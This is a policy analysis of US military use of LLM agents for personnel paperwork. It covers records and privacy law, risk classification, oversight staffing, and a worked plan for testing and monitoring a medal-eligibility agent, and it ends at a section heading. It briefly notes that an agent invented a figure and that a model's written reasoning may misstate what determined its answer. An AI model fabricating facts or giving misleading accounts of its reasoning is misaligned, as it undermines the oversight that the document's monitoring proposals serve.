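Soldiers may value their evaluations less if they are told that an LLM helped to write them. Burke worries that AI-written paperwork makes subordinates feel they are not a priority, and thinks some would rather have no feedback than AI feedback, even if it were correct. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) offers some support for this, citing experiments in which evaluators rated academic texts lower when a label attributed them to AI, even if the label was false. Without labels, evaluators had trouble telling which texts AI had written.

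If a leader decides it is better to say nothing and a sergeant later finds the same three sentences in a friend's evaluation, the sergeant will probably think less of both the evaluation and the leader.

The reply to Burke is that AI frees leaders to spend time with their people. Burke accepts that leaders have too little time. If a captain saves four hours on evaluations and spends them talking to the lieutenants, the lieutenants are better off. But the captain may instead spend them on other paperwork or do little with them. Burke cites an Anthropic study in which some workers admitted finishing routine tasks quickly with AI and then zoning out.

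The order of the steps probably matters more than who writes the sentences. If the captain first tells a lieutenant in person what went well and what didn't, and then uses an LLM to tidy the written version, the lieutenant has already had the captain's attention.

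## Rules and oversight bodies

In 2025 the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, told the service to treat prompts, and the text an AI system produces from them, as potential government records. A captain who uses an LLM to tidy a lieutenant's evaluation may therefore create an official record before the lieutenant reads it. This is one of several US rules that apply to administrative agents. Most are older than GenAI.mil, and some bind the armed forces much more firmly than others.

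### Records and privacy

Garciga's instructions, in the Department of the Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection* (2025), apply across the Army, including the Guard and Reserve, until the Army replaces or withdraws them. They cover AI systems and low-code platforms such as Agent Designer, which let people build software with little or no programming. The owner of a system or application must record prompts, replies and later corrections in a form that an auditor can trace. If an agent put the invented 40 percent into Sergeant Park's award, the Army should be able to find the exchange that produced it.

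In practice, it may not be able to. One paragraph of the memo has owners keep all interactions as official records, while the next has them work out which parts qualify. It is also unclear who owns an agent that a clerk builds on GenAI.mil, since the department runs the platform. If the clerk owns it, the clerk has to document the criteria for sorting prompts into records and non-records, and someone who built the agent in an afternoon is unlikely to do that. Guidance also goes out of date easily. The memo's own references include a 2024 White House memo on AI that the White House replaced in April 2025.

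The Privacy Act of 1974 is harder to set aside because Congress passed it. When an agency uses a record to decide something about a person, the act requires the record to be accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair to that person. An office that let an AI agent misfile leave records for months could break this rule even if no outsider ever saw the data.

Congress added a rule on computer matching in 1988 that suits AI agents well. When an agency compares payroll or personnel databases to find people to take action against, it generally has to verify the result independently and notify the person before acting. If an agent compared leave and pay records and found an apparent overpayment to a sergeant, the agency would generally have to take both steps before docking the sergeant's pay. The rule does not protect a soldier whom an agent leaves off an awards list, because nobody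 has taken action against that soldier.

### The 2026 strategy and the 2022 pathway

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January has seven flagship projects, two of which, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, concern office work. Enterprise Agents is supposed to produce a playbook for developing and deploying agents quickly and securely. The playbook is the nearest thing to a department policy for administrative agents, but the department does not appear to have published it. All seven projects had six months, until early July, to give users a first demonstration.

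Much of the strategy is about speed. It requires new commercial models to reach staff within 30 days of public release, so the model behind a leave agent could change soon after an office had tested it. The department's AI office must report every month on how fast the flagship projects deploy their tools, and must measure how much staff use AI systems and how the systems affect the mission. The strategy does not require anyone to count errors, though a good measure of that effect would include them.

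The AI office can also order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. An office that refuses a request from the AI office has seven days to justify the refusal to the chief technology officer. The Privacy Act still limits who may see a personnel file, but a personnel officer may find it easier to agree to a request than to defend a refusal within a week.

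The strategy's monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, which makes it the strategy's most important provision for the other rules. The strategy lists testing and certification among the likely sources of such barriers. The board cannot waive the Privacy Act, but it could presumably waive a departmental rule that requires testing an agent before sharing it.

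The older *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, from 2022, set out 64 "lines of effort" for putting five ethical principles from 2020 into practice. Under those principles, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Congressional Research Service still listed the strategy among the department's guidance in June 2026.

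Nobody seems to have cancelled the pathway, but its standing has changed. Under the heading "Responsible AI", the January strategy calls for models without ideological "tuning" and without vendors' restrictions on lawful military use. It also orders the AI office to align all existing AI guidance with the strategy. The new definition is of little use to a personnel office, because a model could pass a benchmark for political objectivity and still leave intelligence officers off a list. The older principles of equity and reliability apply directly to that mistake.

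Congress has added a few requirements. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2022 required the department to review its uses of AI and set performance objectives and metrics for them. The act for fiscal 2026 orders it to form a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. The Congressional Research Service also notes recent legislation on exploring AI for particular jobs, including calculating housing allowances. That job would be a good early test of the framework, because an agent's mistake would affect the money a family has for rent.

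### Are personnel uses "low-risk" in law?

The main federal rule on AI risk is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo by the White House budget director (Vought, 2025). It covers nearly all executive agencies, and its definition of an agency expressly includes military departments. Agencies must apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI or stop using it. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal.

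Under the memo, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as a person's civil rights or safety. The memo also lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including decisions on pay, promotion, performance management and discipline in federal employment, according to *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from OPM, the government's civilian personnel agency. On the face of it, then, software that helps decide promotions is high-risk.

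The memo does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system. Federal law defines such systems to include those critical to military missions, but it excludes routine administrative applications, such as payroll and personnel management, from that part of the definition. The case-management platform at HRC, the Army's personnel command, therefore looks like an ordinary system. GenAI.mil is harder to classify because staff use it for operational staff estimates as well as leave requests. Its IL5 authorization does not settle which kind it is, since IL5 covers both.

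The other complication is the phrase "federal employment". It clearly covers the Defense Department's civilian staff, but the law usually treats soldiers separately because they serve under an enlistment or a commission, so the presumption may not apply to a sergeant. The general definition could still apply, since a lost promotion is a significant effect by any ordinary standard, but the Army would have to decide that.

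Until June 2026, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) filled part of this gap. It covered AI in national security systems and had a separate category for uses that affect federal personnel, a term that most naturally includes service members. DataGuidance, a legal information service, summarises the safeguards the framework required for that category.

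| | 2025 budget office memo | 2024 national security framework |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those outside national security systems | National security systems |
| Personnel decisions | Presumed high-impact in federal employment | A category of their own |
| Safeguards | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, oversight, appeals | Risk assessment, realistic testing, operator training, oversight |
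| Status in December 2026 | In force | Parent memorandum rescinded |

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy group EPIC, it rescinded and replaced the Biden-era memorandum that the framework accompanied. The framework presumably lapsed too. EPIC objects that the new memorandum requires respect for privacy and civil liberties but gives agencies little information on how to achieve it.

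The administration would reply that NSPM-11 has its own safeguards. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", with clear lines of accountability. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) notes that the memorandum also orders agencies to update their AI policies. Those updates could bring back a category for personnel. For now, oddly, a promotion tool may need an impact assessment on an ordinary personnel system but not if the Army moves it to a national security system.

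### When the software is the "principal basis"

OPM's guidance on AI in civilian hiring is also useful for military back-office work. Under that guidance, human oversight does not by itself take a use out of the high-impact class. The classification depends on whether someone independently reviews and evaluates the AI's output before adopting it, so that the decision has its own justification.

Under that test, the LLM's draft is not the principal basis for the medal if the colonel compares Park's award justification with the maintenance records. If the colonel has two minutes and no records, it arguably is, despite the signature. Whether a medal counts as a significant effect is less certain, but Army medals can earn points towards promotion to sergeant. An agent that reformats a memo or finds the right paragraph of the leave policy is low-risk under almost any reading.

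The Army's pilot for screening sergeants is the clearest case. A board independently reviews the sergeants who stay on the list, but the decision to remove the others rests almost entirely on the software's output. If the memo covers soldiers, the Army should treat this tool as high-impact, even if officials describe the board as the decision-maker.

Agencies have the final say on whether an AI use is high-impact, according to the law-firm analysis *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Civilian agencies must make those decisions public. The Department of Veterans Affairs classed 215 of its AI uses as high-impact in its inventory, so a veterans' group can read the list and argue about what is missing. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), auditors chose civilian examples partly from published inventories, but they needed officials'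 help with a classified Defense Department list of more than 200 AI activities.

The large number at Veterans Affairs does not mean its AI is more dangerous than the Army's. Both agencies could use similar software on the same person's case, but only Veterans Affairs has to publish how it classifies the risk. For example, a veteran might get an answer about a discharge paper from an agent at the Army's HRC and then submit the paper to Veterans Affairs for a benefit.

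According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October report to Congress, the Defense Department counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026. Two months later, staff had built over 103,000 agents on GenAI.mil. The department may count the whole platform as one use. That would be reasonable for an inventory, but it would not distinguish an agent that tidies memos from one that picks out soldiers for awards.

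### The law on promotion boards

Federal law gives officers a protection in promotion that sergeants lack. An officer promotion board must have at least five members, who swear to act without prejudice or partiality, and a majority must recommend each officer selected. The board must also consider every eligible officer in the promotion zone (those whose turn has come) and those whom earlier boards passed over, with a few exceptions, such as officers about to leave the service.

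Software that removed "uncompetitive" captains before the board saw their files would be hard to reconcile with that duty, which is presumably why the Army says it needs new authority from Congress before it can extend its screening to officers. The law is looser for officers below the zone, who are not yet due for consideration. The services may limit the board's consideration to those who seem exceptionally well qualified, so the Army might already have some room to use software to screen this group.

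Army regulations govern the boards for sergeants, and the Army can change its own regulations. This probably explains why the pilot began with sergeants.

If Congress does grant the authority, the effect on officers' right to consideration will depend on the law's wording. A law that only let software put the files in order would keep that right mostly intact, but one that let software exclude files would end it for some officers.

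### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes less sharply between office and battlefield uses of AI. Its directive on dependable AI, JSP 936 (November 2024), applies the ministry's ethical principles to AI across defence. Teams must assess a system's ethical risks and manage them for as long as it is in use, and each major part of the ministry needs a senior officer responsible for this. A British promotion tool would therefore fall under the directive whether or not it ran on a national security system. However, JSP 936 is an internal directive, so its enforcement depends on the ministry itself.

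The EU's AI Act classes AI for recruitment, promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of workers' performance as high-risk, with duties that include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. But it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A Dutch bank that used AI to screen staff for promotion would have to meet the high-risk rules, while the Dutch army could probably use a tool made only for its own soldiers without meeting any of them.

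The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it does not automatically cover everything a defence ministry does. Hiring a civilian accountant, for example, is not obviously a military purpose. A company that sells the same personnel software to banks and armies must still comply because of its bank customers, and the army may benefit as a result. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone those for employment until December 2027.

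Neither the American nor the European rules treat promotion software in civilian offices as low-risk. Soldiers face about the same risk from it as civilian employees, and may face more, because they cannot resign at two weeks' notice and take a similar job elsewhere.

### Who oversees the rules

CDAO, the Defense Department's AI office, writes the guidance on responsible AI, and the services carry it out. GAO found that CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The ten posts date from a 2023 staffing memo and include an AI ethicist. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

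The division's job is to supply guidance and tools so that others can examine their own systems, and the shortage matters most for that work. In April 2026, four years after the department set the pathway's 64 lines of effort, 29 were still incomplete.

The department also has a Responsible AI Working Council, where the services are supposed to compare problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during that time. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out what others were doing while it set up its own oversight. The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

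GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. In four cases, the respondents said that no requirement for the system matched the department's responsible-AI tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Seven respondents said that somebody would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know. GAO itself said that ten cases are too few to describe the whole department, and the survey took place in the summer of 2025, before GenAI.mil opened. But each organisation chose which use to present to the auditors, so a clerk's leave agent is unlikely to have better monitoring than these systems.

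GAO recommended giving the council a charter and dealing with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both recommendations by email, and both remain open. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations, still open in May 2026, on AI collaboration and the department's AI workforce. In an earlier report on that workforce, GAO had asked the department to put somebody in charge of defining who belongs to it.

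In a 2024 evaluation by the DoD Office of Inspector General, CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. The inspector general still closed one of them because CDAO showed that it had completed an implementation plan required by the department's 2023 AI strategy. That was a fair reason to close it, but the 29 unfinished lines of effort suggest that completing a plan is weak evidence that the work was done. The follow-up evaluation that the inspector general announced in June 2026 may show whether more has changed.

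In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to refer to AI as "super intelligence", and the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) explains in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the change of term does not alter any existing regulation. The office's website now names only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, Andy Mapes. Savan Kong, formerly the department's chief experience officer, told Vincent that removing such information makes "a hard transition even harder". A battalion with a faulty agent would have trouble finding out whom to call.

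### Speed and review

Hegseth's strategy rests on the claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials see a race with other countries' armed forces in which each month spent on approvals gives the other side a month to learn. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," the chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth described barriers in testing and authorization as "operational risks". Mapes argued in Federal News Network's *CDAO’s Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026) that moving his office under the technology chief had let it work faster, though some analysts had warned that the move would sideline it.

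Competition with adversaries is a weaker argument for adopting AI quickly in office work, since no adversary gains much if a Good Conduct Medal is a month late. Officials can make a better argument by pointing to the current paper process, which has left at least one sailor without pay for months. A review that delayed a good pay agent by a year would also harm people, though no audit would record that harm.

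Critics reply that the department is cutting the staff who would notice mistakes while it speeds up. They can point to the vacancies in the Responsible AI Division and to Hegseth's order to cut the weapons-testing office from 126 civilian posts to 30, described in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets NSPM-11 as a shift in priority from governance to adoption. A former military official told Vincent that without transparency there was a real risk of AI "being misused or misapplied".

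The two sides disagree about whether review slows adoption. The 2022 pathway presented responsible AI as a way to speed adoption, because people use a tool sooner if they have reason to trust it. VECTOR, which the Army had to take offline for a belated review, offers some support for this view. But GenAI.mil gained more than a million users while the responsible-AI office was mostly empty, so a lack of review does not stop people from using a tool, though it may stop them from relying on it for anything important.

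For most office agents, the officials have the stronger case. An agent that one section uses to draft meeting notes needs a sensible builder and perhaps a page of guidance, and a committee would add little. Promotion screening is different because boards for a given rank usually meet about once a year, so the Army could spend several months checking whom the software excludes and still be ready for the next board.

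## Testing an agent before use and checking it in use

Promotion software is hard to test because whether a sergeant is competitive for promotion is partly a matter of opinion. Software that checks eligibility for a time-in-service medal is easier to test, because a careful clerk can establish whether each soldier meets the criteria. An office that can't show that its medal checker works is unlikely to be able to show that its promotion screening works.

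Suppose a state's National Guard has 10,000 soldiers, and about 3,000 of them become eligible for the Army Reserve Components Achievement Medal in a year. Its headquarters wants an agent to find them. As in Sergeant Cole's case, an LLM fills in fixed fields from each soldier's records, and an ordinary program counts the qualifying years. The agent then puts the soldier on the commander's list, leaves the soldier off, or refers the file to a clerk if a fact is missing.

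### Stating the claim

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The claim must be specific enough for a test result to clearly disprove it, which "the agent is accurate" is not. The headquarters could claim that, in every branch the agent covers, it leaves fewer than 1 percent of eligible soldiers off the list, includes fewer than 3 percent of ineligible ones and refers at most 5 percent of files to a clerk.

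The limits differ because a missed soldier loses a medal, and perhaps some points towards promotion, while a clerk can remove a wrongly listed name in about ten minutes. Referrals are limited because an agent could avoid missing anyone by referring every file, which would save no time.

A single accuracy figure would hide these differences. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the same point about agent tests in general, since a reply in the wrong format and a deleted database count equally as failures in such a figure.

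An agent with a miss rate of 1 percent would still miss 30 soldiers a year. That would be a large improvement if the clerks now miss 5 percent but a step back if they miss half a percent, and few offices know their clerks' current rate.

The claim also needs limits of use. This agent checks one medal, under one edition of the regulation, for soldiers in this state's units. It can read records but not change them, and it never submits an award. If a neighbouring state with different forms copies the agent, the evidence does not apply there.

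### Cases with known answers

Test cases can come from old award rounds, but the lists from those rounds leave out soldiers the clerks overlooked. If the agent found one of those soldiers, it would be marked wrong. Two clerks should therefore decide each test file from the records, without seeing the old result or each other's answer, and somebody who knows the regulation well should settle any disagreements.

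Published tests also have grading errors. The Princeton University researchers found some in a customer-service test, where the errors made agents look overconfident when they had been right. After they removed the faulty tasks, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

The headquarters could start with 200 deliberately difficult files, 40 of each of these kinds:

- a gap between enlistments, with and without time in the Ready Reserve
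- a year just above or below 50 points
- a call-up that lets a soldier qualify with two years instead of three
- a move into or out of full-time Guard service
- a faint, crooked or partly cut-off scan

Some of these may be too rare to find 40 real examples, especially in small branches. Clerks can make more by altering copies of ordinary records, but they should print and rescan the altered copies, because a clean digital page is easier to read than a real scanned record.

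The agent's builder should not see the test files beforehand. If the agent fails on one and the builder corrects the agent, passing the same file later shows only that the correction worked, so the headquarters needs new files for the next test.

The results should be reported separately for each kind of file, because a low overall failure rate can hide a high rate for one kind. For example, if an agent fails on five of 200 files, and all five are among the 40 with a gap between enlistments, its failure rate is 2.5% overall but 12.5% for those 40.

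These files can't show how often the agent will be wrong in ordinary use, because most soldiers' records are simpler. NIST's statistical guidance similarly distinguishes a model's score on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions like them. To estimate the error rate in ordinary use, the headquarters needs the records of soldiers chosen at random.

### How many cases are enough

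If the agent misses a share *p* of eligible soldiers, the chance that it gets *n* randomly chosen ones right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent. For small error rates, this gives a simple rule:

**If *n* random cases show no error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*.**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. About 300 cases without an error therefore support the claim that an agent misses under 1 percent, and 3,000 support the claim that it misses under 0.1 percent. An agent that actually missed 1 percent would get through 300 cases without an error only about one time in 20.

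When estimating how often the agent misses eligible soldiers, *n* counts only those soldiers. A random sample of 300 files would include about 90 of them, so even a perfect result would support only the claim that the agent misses fewer than 3.3 percent of eligible soldiers.

The test can continue after an error, but one error raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. With one error, the headquarters would need about 475 eligible soldiers to support the claim of "under 1 percent". The headquarters should fix the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good makes it easier for a bad agent to pass.

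Requiring 300 perfect answers can also reject good agents. An agent that missed half a percent of soldiers, well within the claim, would pass only about 22 percent of the time. A larger sample that allows a few errors is fairer.

An overall sample can also hide a failure like the one that left out the intelligence officers. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 eligible soldiers are in medical units, and the agent misses one in five of them because their orders have an unusual layout, but misses nobody else. Its overall missed rate is 0.4 percent, and a random sample of 300 eligible soldiers has about a 30 percent chance of showing no errors at all. The headquarters could truthfully announce a rate under 1 percent while 12 medical soldiers went without their medal. The claim therefore has to hold in each branch.

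Repeated runs show whether an agent's mistakes are random or recur on the same files. The Princeton University team ran every task five times when it tested 14 models. Suppose two agents each miss six of 300 soldiers on every run. If one agent always misses the same six, the builder can look for what those files have in common. If the other misses soldiers at random, about 29 will be missed at least once in five runs. Taking the majority answer from three runs would cut the second agent's miss rate from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent but leave the first agent's unchanged. Five runs on the same 300 soldiers still give a sample size of 300, not 1,500.

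The tester should vary the input as well. The Princeton researchers found that agents often coped with a failed connection but went wrong when somebody reworded a request. For the medal checker, the tester could reword the instructions, change the order of the columns or use another office's scanner.

### Running the agent beside the clerks

In a parallel run, the clerks do the year's award round as usual while the agent processes the same files. Only the person running the test sees the agent's list, so it can't affect anyone's medal or influence the clerks. Afterwards, an experienced clerk goes back to the records wherever the two lists disagree. Having two clerks decide thousands of randomly chosen files instead would take longer than an ordinary award round.

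If the clerks overlook 5 percent of eligible soldiers, and their mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, they will find about 95 percent of the soldiers it misses. But if the clerks and the agent misread the regulation in the same way, their lists will agree and the comparison won't reveal the error. Somebody should therefore decide a sample of the agreed files again from scratch. The parallel run also provides the clerks' missed rate, which the headquarters needs to judge whether 1 percent is good enough.

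Suppose the results are as follows.

| Branch | Eligible soldiers | Missed by the agent | Upper bound on missed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry | 900 | 2 | 0.70% |
| Transportation | 680 | 2 | 0.93% |
| Engineers | 520 | 1 | 0.91% |
| Artillery | 310 | 0 | 0.97% |
| Medical | 60 | 0 | 5% |

The agent made no mistakes on medical soldiers' files, but the evidence for that branch is the weakest. At 60 files a year, it would take five years to reach 300, and the model would have changed several times by then. The headquarters should leave the medical branch and the other small branches to the clerks. Together, these branches account for about 2,000 files, which would take the clerks roughly 330 hours at ten minutes each. The agent can handle the other 8,000.

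Each bound can be too low up to 5 percent of the time. Across four branches, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be almost 19 percent, so checking has to continue after release.

The headquarters should still release the agent in stages. It could begin with one battalion, where the clerks see the agent's list but continue to open every file. A battalion with 150 eligible soldiers is too small to confirm the missed rate, since even a perfect result would support only a claim that the rate is under 2 percent. But this stage can show whether referred files reach a clerk and whether the clerks start skipping files once they have a list. If it goes well, the agent can cover all four branches, with clerks checking the listed names and a sample of the rest.

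Letting the agent enter medals in the personnel system would need a new claim and a new test, because a parallel run of its lists does not show whether it would write to the right soldier's record.

### Checking the agent in use

Of the 8,000 soldiers the agent covers, about 5,600 are not eligible. If the agent missed 1 percent of the eligible ones, 24 of them would be among the soldiers left off the list, or about one in 233. To show that the agent missed less than 1 percent of eligible soldiers, a clerk would have to open about 700 of the left-off soldiers' files at random and find nobody who should have been listed.

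The headquarters can also use the same sample as a stopping rule, for example by stopping the agent if the 700 files contain three or more missed soldiers. Under this rule, an agent that misses 0.2 percent of eligible soldiers would be stopped by chance about 2 percent of the time, while one that misses 2 percent would be stopped about 94 percent of the time.

The agent still saves time after this checking. The clerks used to spend about 1,330 hours a year on the 8,000 files. If they now open 2,500 listed files, 400 referred ones and the sample of 700, they spend 600 hours. That saves more than 700 hours a year, minus the time the headquarters spends on tests.

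The clerks should also look directly for likely mistakes, for example by checking everyone who has three years with 50 points but is not on the list. They must not count those files in the random sample, or the estimate will be wrong.

Some events should stop the agent at once, such as opening a record outside its units or changing anything. It should also be stopped if it misses two soldiers for the same reason, because it has probably missed others. The clerks then have to take the work back, which they can do only if some of them still know how to do it.

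For each file, the log should contain the model version, the instructions, the edition of the regulation, the fields the LLM filled in and the result. Complete logs can reveal errors that final results miss. The Princeton researchers went through the complete logs of a customer-service test and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which the final scores did not show. A model's written reasoning is not sufficient evidence of how it reached an answer, because the reasoning may leave out or misstate what determined the result.

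Logs of personnel work are also personal data, so the headquarters has to limit who can read them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the conflict between monitoring and privacy among the problems practitioners raised at three NIST workshops in 2025.

The headquarters should retest the agent whenever the model, the instructions, the forms or the regulation change. The department's 30-day rule for new models could make this necessary several times a year. A newer model may not be more dependable, since the Princeton team found that accuracy rose steadily while reliability barely improved among models released between early 2024 and late 2025.

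Rerunning the difficult files takes little staff time. If the regulation has changed, the clerks must first update the expected answers, or the agent will be marked wrong for applying the new rule correctly. The headquarters could also run the same 50 files every Monday, which might reveal an unannounced model change.

An incident register lists each mistake, how somebody found it, how many soldiers it affected and what the office did about it. At the NIST workshops, one participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others didn't know where to report odd model behaviour that wasn't a security flaw. A clerk who built an agent may be reluctant to report its mistakes. The Princeton comment recommends learning from aviation, where crews can report incidents anonymously. A shared register would be more useful than one per office, because when units copy one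 another's agents, they also copy the agents' faults.

Each agent also needs an owner and an end date. The owner should be a post, such as the headquarters' awards officer, rather than a named person. After a year the agent should stop working unless the owner renews it with new test results.

### The assurance case

The headquarters can now set out its argument for using the agent in four branches for one year. All the results are invented.

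| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It misses fewer than 1% of eligible soldiers in each branch | A parallel run with 5 missed out of 2,410, and every upper bound below 1% | The clerks may share some of its mistakes |
| It lists fewer than 3% of ineligible soldiers in each branch | Under 1.5% in each branch, with every upper bound below 3% | Clerks may stop checking the list properly |
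| It refers at most 5% of files | 4% in each branch during the parallel run | A new form could raise the number |
| It copes with difficult records | No failures on 200 new difficult files, each run five times | Forty of each kind can't rule out a failure rate of 7% |
| It cannot change a record | The personnel system refused every attempt in testing | Somebody may widen its permissions later |
| The office will notice if it gets worse | The Monday files, the yearly sample and the register | Rare mistakes may go unnoticed for months |

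The colonel who approves the agent for use should sign this page. It gives the colonel something more specific to question than a general assurance that the team has tested the agent. If an auditor later finds that the clerks had been copying the agent's list during the parallel run, the top row fails, and it is clear to everyone that the approval should lapse too.

### Official guidance

According to nearly all the official guidance, testing has to continue after release. The guidance varies in how fully it covers measurement, documents and the people responsible.

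According to *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the toolkit from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) has a prescreening guide for deciding whether to use generative AI at all, followed by questions for each stage of a project and 33 tools for risks particular to generative AI. The prescreening guide could be the most useful part for a personnel office, which may find that it needs only an ordinary program. However, the toolkit dates from December 2024, 15 months before Agent Designer, and CDAO's public list of resources includes no newer testing guidance for generative AI. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is slightly newer, but it covers testing during development.

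British guidance puts more weight on documents and named officials. In 2026 the Defence AI Centre published a handbook to help teams follow the Ministry of Defence's directive, JSP 936. Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence* that the handbook has templates for a "model card", which records a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and a "system card", which covers the whole system and its surroundings. The handbook also sets out which evidence goes to which official, and treats assurance as a cycle.

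The distinction between the two cards is useful for the medal checker. Its LLM might read dates almost perfectly while the counting program applied an old rule, and probably only the system card would reveal the error. But outsiders can't fully judge the British approach. According to the AI Knowledge Tree, a set of discussion cards for defence AI teams, the second part of JSP 936, which contains the ethical risk assessment toolkit, is not public.

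The British civil service has a broader framework. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) summarises the framework's 11 principles, which include monitoring for change, and notes that fixed rules, predictive models and chatbots need different tests. The medal checker combines fixed rules with an LLM, so it would need tests for both.

NIST's guidance is strongest on measurement. Its January 2026 draft, described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. That is of limited use to a Guard headquarters because nobody publishes a benchmark for Guard medals. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) fits better because it offers a four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own goals, and it covers agents. It was also a draft, with comments due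 by 6 October, and both documents are voluntary.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has published advice on computer-graded tests, which often use another LLM as the grader. A simple program can grade the medal checker by comparing its answers with the correct ones. Grading an agent that drafts citations might require an LLM, and people would then have to check the LLM's marks as well.

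Less guidance exists for monitoring an agent in use than for testing it beforehand. Participants in the NIST workshops complained of a lack of monitoring standards, and Rao and colleagues found that practitioners were often unsure what to measure. The sampling plan and stopping rule for the medal checker are therefore matters of judgement, and another headquarters could reasonably choose stricter ones.

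Most of this guidance is also written for project teams. CDAO wrote its toolkit for project leaders, and NIST wrote its benchmark draft mainly for technical staff. Most people who build agents on GenAI.mil are probably not project leaders or technical staff.

### More than 100,000 agents

Checking 300 files for each of the first 103,000 agents on GenAI.mil, at ten minutes a file, would take about 5 million hours, or a year's work for nearly 2,900 people. Most of those agents were used too little to justify that effort. The department could instead match the testing to the harm an agent can do.

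| Use | Example | Before use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private drafting | Tidying the builder's own memos | A page of guidance | Expires after 90 days without use |
| Shared help | Answering questions about leave policy | An owner and 30 questions with known answers | Retest when the policy changes |
| Affecting a named person | Finding soldiers due a medal | A full assurance case | Sampling, a stopping rule and a register |
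| Changing records or excluding people | Editing pay, or screening sergeants for promotion | A full case checked by independent testers | The same, with fresh approval for each new model |

The platform could do much of the sorting automatically, because it records who shares an agent, how many people use it and which systems it can reach. An agent that spread from one user to 50 could lose its private status until somebody tested it.

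An agent's permissions don't always show what it will be used for, though. An agent with no access to a personnel system could still offer soldiers the kind of comparison with their peers that VECTOR promised. Builders should therefore have to state whether anyone will use the output to make a decision about a named person. Some will give the convenient answer, so the department would need to check a sample of the replies.

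If 1 percent of the 103,000 agents needed a full test, the checking would take about 50,000 hours, or fewer than 30 people for a year. Sharing tests would reduce that further. For example, HRC could test one medal checker for the whole Guard, and each state would then test it only on its own forms and scans.

Sharing a test set among many competing agents would work less well. If 100 agents each missed exactly 1 percent of eligible soldiers, about five would get through 300 cases without an error, and their builders would believe their agents were better than the other 95. Units would be safer copying an agent that has already passed. The platform should withdraw the agent's tested status as soon as anyone edits its instructions.

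## Extending agents from paperwork to military operations

The 82nd Airborne Division has to be able to deploy anywhere in the world within 18 hours. Tools that Warrant Officer Charles Davis built from personnel, equipment and property data show commanders in the division's intelligence battalion at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, how much of the battalion could deploy. The tools have begun to spread to the brigade above it, according to DefenseScoop. The data are ordinary office records, but a commander may use the result to decide who deploys.

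Davis built the tools in Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines data from many military sources. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reported that US forces relied on the same platform to identify priority targets in the air campaign that began on 28 February 2026. One platform can therefore host tools for both counting fit soldiers and picking targets, although these tools need very different tests.

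### How a wrong date becomes a wrong readiness report

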